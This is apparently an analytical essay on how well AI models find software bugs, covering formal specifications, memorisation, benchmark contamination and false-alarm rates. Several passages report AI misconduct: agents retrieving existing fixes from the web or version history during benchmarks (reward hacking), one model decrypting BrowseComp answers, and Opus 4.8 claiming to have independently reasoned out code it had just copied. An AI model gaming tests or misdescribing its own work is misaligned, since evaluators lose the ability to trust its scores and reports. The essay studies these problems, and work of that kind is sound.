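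Kimina's version made x a natural number (a whole number from zero up). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5, so the step's condition can never be met. In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true when A is never true, so the false step had become a true theorem that a prover could prove. When the researchers gave Kimina the original step, with 45, it correctly made x a real number.

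Bentley's proof of binary search depended on a similar change of type, treating 32-bit integers as integers with no upper limit. A proof that assumes a precondition no caller can satisfy is also uninformative, because it holds whatever the program does.

Cornish and colleagues call it silent correction when a model translating a proof step into Lean fixes an error in the step. They tested for it with 12,784 pairs of steps, each containing one correct step and one deliberately broken one, and had a separate prover try to prove or refute each translation. If the prover could prove the translation of a broken step, the translator had almost certainly corrected the error. All four specialized translators corrected errors often, and the one that handled correct steps best did it most. That makes some sense, because such models are trained to produce statements that Lean can prove. Four general-purpose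 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less.

A checker's error messages can have the same effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the system revised it until Lean accepted it. This removed the student's error, which a translation used for finding bugs would need to preserve.

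### How often do models get the statement right?

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced translations that Lean accepted as well formed for 198 of them. GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these translations, and human reviewers then examined the ones that the judges had rejected. The reviewers found that at least 54 of the 198 differed in meaning from the textbook. Access to Lean's error messages increased the number of translations that the judges accepted, but also the share that they rejected. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 well-formed translations, of which the judges accepted 45 (83%). With the error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they accepted 127 (63%).

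One statement was that a set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is non-empty and closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, and for those Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse to be the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the agent's translation without containing the identity. This error would probably do little harm, because the translated statement is false and a proof attempt would fail. Errors that make a statement easier to prove, like Kimina's, are more worrying.

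Newer models clearly make far fewer translation errors, even allowing for weaknesses in the evidence. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 it rejected. However, Opus 5.5 did part of that review, and nobody reviewed the translations that the judge had accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

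As translators improve, a fallible judge's rejections become less reliable. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are real errors.

These statements had no proofs attached. *Paper2Lean* (2026) reports on 20 research papers that agents turned into Lean projects, all with complete proofs. For one paper, expert reviewers judged 28 of the 32 statements faithful to the original, although Lean had accepted the whole project, including the other four.

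### Specifications that accept wrong programs

A program's specification has to define which inputs are allowed and which outputs are correct, and it can be too strict or too loose about either. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a binary search that should return the first position of a value. A specification might require that no value appears twice in the list, which excludes valid inputs, or omit the requirement that the list is sorted. It might not define what to return when the value is missing. Or it might accept any position that holds the value, in which case a verifier would approve a program that returns the position of the third copy instead of the first.

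Agarwal and colleagues gave models 581 harder tasks of this kind from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They made the specifications executable and ran them on official tests and on "hacks", the inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. A spending limit of $2.50 per task may have lowered these scores.

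GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. So for about a fifth of the tasks, its specification accepted everything it should, but also something it shouldn't. The model usually understood the problem even when its specification was wrong. It solved 153 of 187 such tasks in ordinary Python. When asked to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that a test had shown to be wrong.

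A wrong specification can even make it look as if a bug has been found. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) covers C programs with known faults, for which a good specification should make verification fail. GPT-5.5's specifications made verification fail more often than those of the other models tested, but only about a third of its valid specifications were correct. Many of the failures had nothing to do with the fault, so counting every failed proof as a bug found would greatly overstate how well the method works.

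### What a correct specification is worth

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested whether specifications help a model repair real software. They built a formal specification of the correct behaviour for each of 500 reported issues from Python projects, all with known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix the issues with different kinds of help. A fix counted as successful if it passed tests that the model couldn't see. The ranges cover three different verification tools.

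| What Opus 4.8 received | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Writing its own specification didn't help the model. A model that has misread an issue will probably repeat the misreading in its specification. In a separate audit, about 56% of the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote were good enough. Most of the others were right about the functions they described but covered only part of the behaviour the issue required. Of the specifications from failed repairs, 92% did not pass the audit, compared with 51% of those from successful repairs.

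A correct specification helped substantially, much as a supplied invariant did in Anthropic's informed trials. Part of the gain came from learning where to look, but the specification added about seven points more than the location alone did.

The specification in English did at least as well, so the formal language itself doesn't seem to have raised these scores. Formal language may matter more under stricter checks. Of the 425 fixes that the model produced without help and that passed the hidden tests, auditors found 134 that behave differently from the developers' fix on some input. With the English specification, only 80.0% of the 500 fixes passed such an audit, while 93.6% to 95.0% of those made with a formal specification passed verification. But the checks differed, so the comparison is loose.

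### Bugs outside the proof

lean-zip is a compression library written in Lean. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), a Lean developer named Kim Morrison built it with Claude Code between February and April 2026, in about 660 sessions. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any input under about a gigabyte. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, summed up the achievement as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." He is Lean's chief architect.

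*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in the library that April. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had a Claude agent test it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers with sanitizers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 executions. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but found two flaws elsewhere.

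One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved any theorems. A malicious archive could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The runtime calculated the size of a memory block with an addition that could overflow, as in Bloch's midpoint bug, so the block could be far too small for the data that went into it.

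The blogger compares this with earlier tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, which found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the verified optimizations. lean-zip is weaker evidence than CompCert for the value of proof. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems, so the proved code might have done as well without its proofs. The main theorem also falls short of full correctness, because two functions that copied their input unchanged would satisfy it. Anthropic's 239 proofs are similarly limited, since each covers only what one test program does with a library.

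### Why a bug is easier to establish than its absence

None of these gaps matters much once someone has reproduced a counterexample. The five-line Rust program reads freed memory whether or not Claude's argument about the compiler made sense. Even a poor model of a system can lead to real bugs. Cheng and colleagues report that AI-written descriptions with low conformance scores have reproduced known bugs. A counterexample is only a bug if the software should have the property it violates, as the report about Easter dates showed, but people can judge that by looking at a single case.

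The claim that no bugs remain is much easier to get wrong, because it requires the formal model to match the code, the theorem to match the intention, and everything outside the proof to work. If we were 90% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, we would be only 73% sure that all three held. Errors in this claim also tend to go unnoticed, because a loose specification can let a bug through without alerting anyone, whereas a false alarm is exposed when someone tries to reproduce it.

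Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells formal verification, apply this distinction to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Opus 5.5 formalize the code of Anthropic's agent-building toolkit, and got 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real, but they point out that a run like this doesn't yet settle whether the code is correct. Some readers had taken the post to mean that anyone can now verify software with a short prompt.

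A search for a proof can also end without an answer. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 189 small programs in Lean and try to prove each one correct or incorrect. It proved 29 correct and none incorrect. Another 113 passed their tests, but the model could neither prove nor refute them in 50 attempts at each. Amrollahi and colleagues suspect most of these are correct. Stronger models would probably settle more of them.

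### Ways to narrow the gaps

Supporters of formal verification have answers to these problems. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a mechanical translator, ideally one that has been proved correct, to keep the formal model close to the code. Unlike a language model, it makes the same mistake every time, so fixing one rule corrects every translation that used it. But even a perfect translator can't ensure that the theorem covers everything that matters. For example, a proof about a vote counter could miss double counting if nobody has stated that each ballot counts once.

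Differential testing takes less work. It runs the model and the original program on the same inputs and compares the results. Ma and colleagues use at least 100,000 inputs for each function, which catches many translation errors. But if the two versions differ on one input in a million, 100,000 random inputs will miss the difference about 90% of the time. Differential testing also can't detect a mistake that both versions share.

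The usual way to check the theorem is to have people read it. This is practical because a specification is often far shorter than the program or the proof, but readers make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave three reviewers a random sample of translations, and any two reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of cases. In another set, most of the reviewers approved a translation that was false because it had dropped a condition. Omissions from a specification are even harder to notice, and they were the most common fault in the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote.

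*ProofVMM* (2026) mentions a tool called claimcheck, which translates a formal statement back into ordinary language to check whether its meaning has changed. The translation back can also be wrong, and in three of LeanSide's cases the translations in both directions were wrong. Ma and colleagues test their specifications on programs that ought to fail, including the code from before the fix and versions with small deliberate errors. These tests can show that a specification catches those errors, but not that it would catch others.

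None of these measures is aimed at the software that verified code runs on. Even if lean-zip had been translated perfectly and everyone had agreed on every word of its theorems, the overflow that ordinary fuzzing found in Lean's runtime would still have been there.

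## Are the bugs found by reasoning or remembered?

A reproduced counterexample shows that a bug is real, however the model found it. But to predict whether the model will find other bugs, we need to know whether it reasoned its way to this one or remembered it. Language models train on huge amounts of public text, including open-source code and discussions of its bugs. A benchmark of old bugs therefore risks contamination, meaning that its answers are in the model's training data.

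If a model submits a list of a billion entries that breaks Bloch's binary search, it could have arrived at that list in at least four ways.

| How the model found the bug | What it did in this case | Evidence that would point to this |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a published bug | Remembered Bloch's 2006 article about this line | It can describe the bug without seeing the code |
| Recognised a familiar pattern | Knew that averaging two integers this way often overflows | It also objects to the line in programs whose lists can never be that long |
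| Carried over a known fix | Saw that the project had repaired one binary search and looked for others | Its log shows it reading the earlier fix, and it fails without the project's history |
| Derived a violation from the program's rules | Asked what guarantees that low + high fits in 32 bits, and found nothing | It finds violations of rules peculiar to one program, and changes its verdict when a small edit makes the rule hold |

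Several of these can apply to the same bug. The agent that Maaz and colleagues ran on Python packages found a function, `item_hash`, that gave every list the same hash. A hash is a short value computed from data, and different data should nearly always give different hashes. The function sorted the list with a Python method that returns `None`, then hashed that return value instead of the list. This is a common mistake in Python, so a model could recognise it on sight. But the agent caught it by testing that different inputs have different hashes, which is a rule about what the function is for. The test records that rule, whereas an argument in ordinary language usually gives less evidence of how a bug was found.

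### Asking the models what they remember

All 21 bugs in Anthropic's benchmark were already public, some for as long as ten years. To check whether the models had seen the bugs in training, the researchers asked each model about all 21 without providing the source code, as Pogorelec describes. According to Antipov, the newer models remember some of the old bugs, so part of their lead over the older models may come from memory.

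A recall check can put an upper limit on how many bugs a model found from memory. If a model finds 15 bugs and can recall four, it found at least 11 that it couldn't recall. But this only works if the check detects every memory, and simply asking the model probably doesn't.

OpenAI questioned models much more persistently in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which concerns a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects that a model has to fix. GPT-5, which could see the answers, questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns and changed its approach as it went. All three reproduced details of some problems or fixes. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to reproduce the fix's new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. GPT-5.2 needed a fragment of the problem description, and then supplied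 a condition that the fragment didn't mention.

The third example, which OpenAI presents as memory of the fix, is weaker than it looks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so they were part of the old program. The model had clearly memorized some of the project's source code. That matters less in a bug-finding test, which gives the model the old source code anyway.

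These examples show that what a model can recall depends on the cue. The source code is a strong cue in a bug-finding test, but Anthropic's recall check left it out. A model might fail to list a SQLite bug when asked, but remember it when it reaches the faulty function. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a coding benchmark, makes the related point that a model that saw a program in training can't necessarily reconstruct it from its behaviour. It compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to answer who or what B is. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that the curse is weaker in recent models but hasn't gone away.

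The invariants may also have helped Mythos 5 recall some of the 13 extra bugs it found with informal proofs in the informed trials. The scores don't show how many it recalled this way. Repeating the recall check with the invariants, but still without the code, would help.

The blind trials of symbolic execution are evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 recalls these bugs just from seeing the code. The model had the same source code and training as in the other trials, but it found none of the 21 bugs. If seeing the faulty function were enough to recall the bug, it should have found a few. This evidence is only moderate, because setting up the symbolic execution engine may have kept the model from reading much of the code.

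### Nine bugs from after the training data

Another way to rule out recall is to test a model on bugs that became public after its training data ends. The blog "I've done some things" did this in May 2026 with *Will It Mythos?*, its benchmark of nine security bugs. The blogger believes all nine are too recent for any tested model to have learned about them in training.

The only help each model got was the name of the file to examine, though it could also read the rest of the project. The blogger argues that naming the file isn't a hint, because auditors normally go through a project file by file. That's fair if someone does run the model on every file, but then the results have to include the total cost and the false alarms from all the other files.

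The models did worse than the blogger expected. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, found four of the nine bugs with no false alarms. The blogger ranks it level with GPT-5.5 and a model called MiMo. Gemma found its fourth bug on an extra attempt, after the software running it had crashed. GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first, with two of the four bugs it tried before using up a $100 budget.

With one run per bug, these scores can't rank the models. Four out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The scores are more useful as evidence about memory. If the blogger is right about the dates, several models found real bugs that they couldn't have read about in training. The models could still have recognised familiar patterns, and nobody asked them to prove anything, so the result doesn't tell us much about informal proofs. The test is also less useful for models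 that finished training later, because the blogger has published details of all nine bugs and those models may have read them.

### Looking up the answer during the test

A model can also look up a bug during the test. The blogger deleted each project's version history but left the models connected to the internet, and saw no sign that they looked up the bugs there.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a model's audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark in which models fix known bugs. The audit found that in 63% of its successes, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's version history. When Cursor blocked both, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The same restrictions lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, so access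 to these sources can inflate a newer model's score even if it barely affected an older one's.

Opus 4.8 succeeded with a retrieved fix on about 55% of all the tasks, but blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points. So it apparently could solve around three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, whether by reasoning or from memory. Similarly, a model that recalls four of the bugs it finds might have found some of those four anyway.

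The score of 87.1% is also suspiciously high. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the older benchmark, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If many of these reject correct fixes, as faulty tasks in the older benchmark did, a model that has never seen the answers is unlikely to score much above 70%. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models this way, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible without inside knowledge. One required a new parameter with a specific name that the problem description didn't mention.

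Cutting the internet connection doesn't always prevent leaks either, because the test machine itself can reveal that a bug has been fixed. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce an old bug in jq, the JSON tool, using the copy installed on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem. Some tests also need the web, such as BrowseComp, which measures how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers.

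### Rewriting the code

Researchers can also disguise an old bug by renaming variables and functions, removing comments and rearranging files, without changing the program's behaviour. A model that relies on recognising the SQLite source code should then do worse, while one that works out what the code does should do about as well as before.

Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, proposes this for a benchmark of security fixes on which his firm, Endor Labs, had confirmed 182 cases of cheating by coding agents. In 137 of them, the model had reproduced a fix from its training data. The instructions had forbidden web searches and version history, which may be why memory was the main problem here and retrieval was the main one at Cursor. The clearest sign was text too specific to match by chance, such as long comments copied word for word, or the catalogue number of a vulnerability that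 the task hadn't mentioned.

Evidence that a model remembered its answer is harder to get when the model is finding bugs than when it is fixing them. A fix may be dozens of lines long and repeat someone else's wording, whereas in Anthropic's benchmark the model's answer is an input that triggers the bug. It would be suspicious if that input contained the same unusual numbers as the developers' own test for the bug, but otherwise there may be nothing to compare.

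A lower score on rewritten code doesn't prove that the model remembered the original, because rewriting can also make code harder to understand. Maaz and colleagues observed that models work out a program's intended rules partly from names and comments. Renaming `low` and `high` to `a` and `b` makes the midpoint line harder for anyone to understand. The comparison therefore needs a control group of bugs that are too new for the model to remember. Suppose rewriting lowers a model's score from 12 to 7 on 20 old bugs, but only from 9 to 8 on 20 new ones. Since the loss of readability should affect both groups about equally, the larger drop on the old bugs would suggest memory.

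Rewriting the code also doesn't hide familiar patterns. An experienced programmer would notice the overflow in `(a + b) / 2` whatever the variables were called, and a model probably would too.

### Showing the model the repaired version

To test whether a model is responding to the bug itself, researchers can give it the faulty and repaired code without saying which is which. In the repaired binary search, the midpoint is `low + (high - low) / 2`. A model that reports an overflow in both versions hasn't identified what makes the faulty one wrong. Its report may be based on the code's appearance or on memorized information that this function once had a bug.

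Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites research on models similar to Mythos, which found that models that detected nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent bugs in code that developers had already fixed. A high score on a test that contains only buggy code is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

It is unclear how far this applies to the newest models. Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Failures of reasoning were among the effects that disappeared most often. Results from a few years ago, in which models could barely tell faulty code from repaired code, are therefore poor evidence about current models.

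Anthropic's benchmark would suit a paired test, since the company already has the buggy and repaired versions of every program. Running the proof method on the repaired versions would show whether the argument now holds at the step where it used to fail. A model could still pass by remembering the fix, so the test would be most informative for recent bugs or rewritten code.

### How one Ghostscript fix led to another bug

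Finding a new bug can still depend on something already known. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. One of the published examples is in Ghostscript, a widely used program that processes PostScript and PDF files.

According to VentureBeat, fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing. Claude then went through the project's version history and found an old fix that added a missing bounds check for a function call in font-handling code. It reasoned that other calls to the same function needed the check too, and found one without it in a different file.

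Claude can't have recalled this bug from a published report, because there wasn't one. But the old fix implied an unwritten invariant, that the program must check the bounds before it calls this function. The developers had therefore given Claude much the same help as Anthropic gave Mythos 5 in the informed trials, though without telling it that the invariant was broken anywhere else. Claude still had to work out what the fix was for and check whether the invariant held in code that the fix hadn't touched, which takes reasoning, but much less than coming up with the invariant.

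Human researchers also look for relatives of known bugs, a standard technique in security work called variant analysis. Anyone who read Bloch's article in 2006 could search their own code for the same midpoint line. Compagna accepts that human developers also rely on what they have seen before, and objects to this only because his benchmark is meant to measure reasoning. It would be odd to dismiss the Ghostscript bug because Claude found it this way, when we would praise a person for doing the same.

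This is a good answer to anyone who says that such bugs don't count, but it doesn't settle what else the model can do. Variant analysis only works where someone has already fixed a similar bug, so a model that depended on it would do best on old projects with long histories, and would gradually run out of similar bugs to find. Published accounts don't state how many of the 500 flaws were found from earlier fixes. If most were, we could infer little from the total about how Claude would do on a program with no such history.

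The case also shows a drawback of strict tests. Deleting the version history stops a model from finding the answer there, but it also removes a source of ideas that a real auditor would use. A model's score on such a test may therefore understate how many bugs it would find in practice.

### Does a written proof show how the model found the bug?

A model could write the same informal correctness proof whether it found the bug by reasoning, remembered it, or spotted a familiar pattern and then looked for an argument to fit. A proof gives a reason to believe something, but it needn't describe how anyone came to believe it. Mathematicians often guess a result first and write the proof afterwards.

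One of Compagna's cases shows that a model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair a flaw in Mako, a Python library for web templates. It found a repaired copy of Mako on the test machine and printed the relevant code. It then wrote that this copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", and reproduced the code character for character, including a comment with the original bug report's number. The log up to that point contained no draft or other sign of independent reasoning.

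A model's written reasoning sometimes shows where an idea came from. When GPT-5.2 solved the task with the unguessable parameter, its reasoning mentioned that the parameter might have been added in version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the release notes. Written reasoning can therefore be good evidence of memory when it includes a detail the model had no other way to know, but the absence of such a detail is poor evidence that the model worked the answer out. Both examples concern repairs, and with only one of each kind, they don't show how often models misdescribe their own work when looking for bugs.

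The order of events in a full log is better evidence than the finished argument of whether a model found a bug by reasoning or remembered it. If the model is given 100,000 lines of database code and goes straight to the faulty function, we should suspect that it remembered where the bug was. If it first checks forty other claims and finds that they hold, the search looks more genuine, though the model could have singled out the function early without recording this in the log.

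Changing the program gives better evidence than either. Suppose a model can't complete a proof of Bloch's binary search because nothing guarantees that low + high fits in 32 bits. We could limit lists to a million entries, which makes the midpoint line safe. If the model now completes the proof, its verdict depends on the reason it gave. If it still reports an overflow, that reason probably wasn't what led it to report one.

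A machine-checked proof doesn't help with this question, because a remembered proof can be just as valid as one that the model worked out.

### Which findings memory can't explain

A model can't have recalled a bug that nobody had published. This rules out recall for the five-line Rust program, the Ghostscript flaw and the eBPF bug from 2020. It should also rule out recall for many of the 316 bugs outside the benchmark that turned up during Anthropic's trials. According to Faisal, Anthropic is reporting 127 of these, and developers had already fixed or knew about the other 189. The model could have recalled any of those 189.

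It is harder to say whether the model derived these bugs from the program's rules. Rust's public tracker lists many similar issues, and Claude could have taken an idea from any of them. The eBPF verifier also has a long record of earlier fixes. The Rust program is so peculiar that simple pattern matching seems unlikely to explain it, but Claude might have started from a known bug in some other kind of expression. Anthropic could test this by checking how closely each new bug resembles the most similar public one.

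The bug most clearly found by reasoning is probably the one that made NumPy return negative samples from the Wald distribution. Maaz and colleagues say that Claude already knew these samples must be positive, but that is a mathematical fact that a person could look up in a textbook, not a memory of the bug. The agent may have remembered its complaint about the `LookupDict` class, since somebody had posted the same one in 2022.

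Recall can't explain the original discovery of the libexpat bug, but if the later proof project found the bug again, its model might have read about it by then.

The benchmark scores remain the most doubtful. Even if Mythos 5 remembered some of the 21 bugs, this didn't help it much in the blind trials, where no method found many more than half of them. Memory is more likely to distort the comparison between models, because each new generation's training data ends later and can include more about the same bugs. Scoring every model only on bugs published after its training data ended would remove most of that advantage, but with 21 bugs spread over ten years, very few would be left for the newest models.

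## How many reports are false, already known or unwanted?

Someone has to read each report a model sends, and a method that is usually wrong can waste more of that person's time than it saves. Precision is the share of a method's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the existing bugs that it finds. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and a model sends 40 reports, 30 of which describe real bugs. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 30%. A more cautious model might send five reports, all correct, and have 100% precision but only 5% recall.

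We can measure precision by checking the reports, but to measure recall we need to know how many bugs the program has, and nobody knows that for real software. Anthropic's benchmark measures recall on 21 bugs that the company picked, which may be easier or harder to find than the rest.

Researchers can estimate how many bugs a program has from the overlap between two independent searches, just as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the overlap between two catches. If each search finds 100 bugs and 20 of them are the same, the program probably has about 500. But the estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same bugs, as searches by language models do.

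### Comparing reports with later fixes

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) use the bugs that maintainers later fixed as a partial list of the bugs that existed. They took 20 open-source projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript as they stood on January 1, 2025. Language models went through the 13,254 changes that developers made over the next 18 months, picked out the bug fixes and checked which of the bugs were already in the code on that date, which left 2,457. The model under test gets only the January 2025 code and no internet access, and another model decides which of its reports match a bug on the list.

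When Paina and colleagues asked coding agents to audit a whole project at once, the agents reported fewer than 100 bugs across all 20 projects and found under 1% of the listed bugs. Splitting the work into 740 sessions, each covering a small group of files, raised that share roughly tenfold. Even then, the best of ten models, GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, found only 20.8% of the listed bugs. It wrote 8,285 reports at a cost of $1,185. Claude Mythos 5, the model in Anthropic's logic-bug trials, wasn't among the ten and might have done better.

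The researchers checked 100 of the list's entries by hand and rejected 12 as wrong. If 12% of the whole list is wrong, the best recall on the correct entries could be as high as 24%.

Precision against the list was at most 8.1% and hardly changed with reasoning effort. When GPT-5.6 Luna's effort went from low to very high, its recall rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, while its precision stayed near 7%. The extra reports were therefore about as likely to match the list as the others, though we might have expected them to be worse if a model finds the obvious bugs first.

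The agent that Maaz and colleagues built to write property-based tests reached 15.5% precision on the ten Python projects with GPT-5.6 Luna, but it found only 0.9% of the bugs. Nobody has evaluated informal correctness proofs on PROBE.

### Real bugs that nobody fixed

PROBE counts a report as right only if maintainers fixed the bug within 18 months, so a precision of 8% does not mean that 92% of the reports were false alarms. Maintainers will fix some of the other reported bugs later. Paina and colleagues estimate that a perfect tool, which reported exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would have a precision of only 26% to 47%.

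A panel of language models checked 100 reports from each of nine models and judged that about 85% described real bugs. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of these bugs would remain unfixed for at least a decade.

It's tempting to conclude that maintainers don't want these reports. The researchers lean this way, arguing that if maintainers were merely short of time, the bugs they left alone would be of the same kinds as the ones they fixed. The kinds do differ:

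| Kind of bug | Share of models' reports | Share of maintainers' fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| Failure on a degenerate value, such as an empty list | 13.9% | 9.1% |
| Missing case for a supported kind of input | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 0.7% | 5.1% |
| Wrong type declaration in the public interface | 1.1% | 4.5% |

But maintainers may not know about the bugs they leave alone. They mostly learn of bugs from users, who notice when a program refuses a valid file much sooner than when it returns a slightly wrong number. A model can find a wrong comparison by reading the code, but it doesn't receive users' complaints. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment made up 10.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 4.7% of the models' reports. Users had not noticed that NumPy could return negative Wald samples, and the maintainers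 were happy to fix the bug once they knew.

Part of the gap may also come from the mix of projects. sqlglot, which parses the database language SQL, accounts for 512 of the 2,457 listed bugs but only 16 of the 740 sessions. SQL has many dialects, so we expect many of sqlglot's bugs to be missing cases and missing table entries.

The models tend to find the same bugs. Among bugs of the same kind, repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. When all nine of its runs found a listed bug, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too, compared with 5% when none of them did. So running several models on a program will uncover fewer new bugs than we might hope, and agreement between them is weak evidence of how many bugs remain.

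Paina and Müller work for LogicStar, which advertised its own bug finder in June with the line that Claude Code can find bugs but LogicStar finds the ones that matter (LogicStar, 2026). PROBE's conclusion fits that marketing. A fairer test of what maintainers want would be to send them a random sample of the unmatched reports and count how many they accept.

### Models judging models

The 85% figure depends on the judgement of a panel of language models. Two models judged each report, and two stronger models judged it again if the first two disagreed. The researchers told every judge to write a program demonstrating the bug, which is better than asking for an opinion. But all four judges were among the ten models being tested, and if two models misread code in the same way, one will confirm the other's mistake.

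In an encouraging check, the researchers graded 180 of the reports themselves without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both decided. The 93% excludes 49 reports, more than a quarter, on which the panel or the human grader reached no verdict, and which were presumably the hard ones. The human graders weren't maintainers of these projects either, so they could have accepted complaints about intended behaviour, like the one about Easter dates.

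The panel confirmed 64% to 73% of the reports from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, and 89% to 95% of those from the other six models. Human reviewers accepted 56% of the reports that an older Claude model wrote about Python packages, so false alarms seem to have become rarer, even if 85% is somewhat too high.

### The 316 other bugs

Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of the 316 extra bugs from Anthropic's logic-bug trials. A reader could take this to mean that 60% of the bugs the model finds are already known or fixed.

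That would be a mistake because, as Antipov notes, the 316 came from old versions of the programs. A model run on the 2005 Java library might have reported Bloch's midpoint bug, and the report would have been correct but useless. A model run on the current version can't report bugs that developers have already fixed. Only known bugs that remain unfixed would still produce redundant reports, and the published count doesn't separate these from the fixed ones.

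The 189 are evidence of good precision, because developers independently agreed that they were bugs, without having seen the model's report, and in many cases thought them worth fixing. The 127 that Anthropic is still reporting don't have this support yet, and some may turn out to be intended behaviour.

The known share is also much higher than in PROBE, where only about 7% of reports matched a later fix, or an estimated 21% to 27% if we allow ten years for fixes. Some of the old versions Anthropic used have had longer to accumulate fixes, and SQLite's developers may fix more of their bugs. Anthropic may also have discarded doubtful reports before it counted. To check, we would need the total number of reports the runs produced. Neither Antipov nor Faisal gives it, so the 316 real bugs could have come from 350 reports or from 3,500.

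### The missing false-alarm rate

Bruce Schneier and David Lie made the same complaint about Anthropic's security work in an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the model to secure their software. Anthropic reported that contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's findings agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time. Schneier and Lie called this result impressive but incomplete, because it doesn't show how often the unfiltered model flagged correct code as vulnerable.

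Anthropic has since published figures that address part of the complaint. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that outside security firms (and in a few cases Anthropic itself) assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real. On November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) put the figure at 94.2% of 6,376 findings of all severities.

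However, the 6,376 are only 17% of the 37,966 candidates on the dashboard, and they aren't a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the more serious ones. If half of the remaining candidates were false, 57% of all candidates would be real. The unfiltered rate that Schneier and Lie asked for is still missing. These findings also include many memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm, so the rate could be worse for logic bugs.

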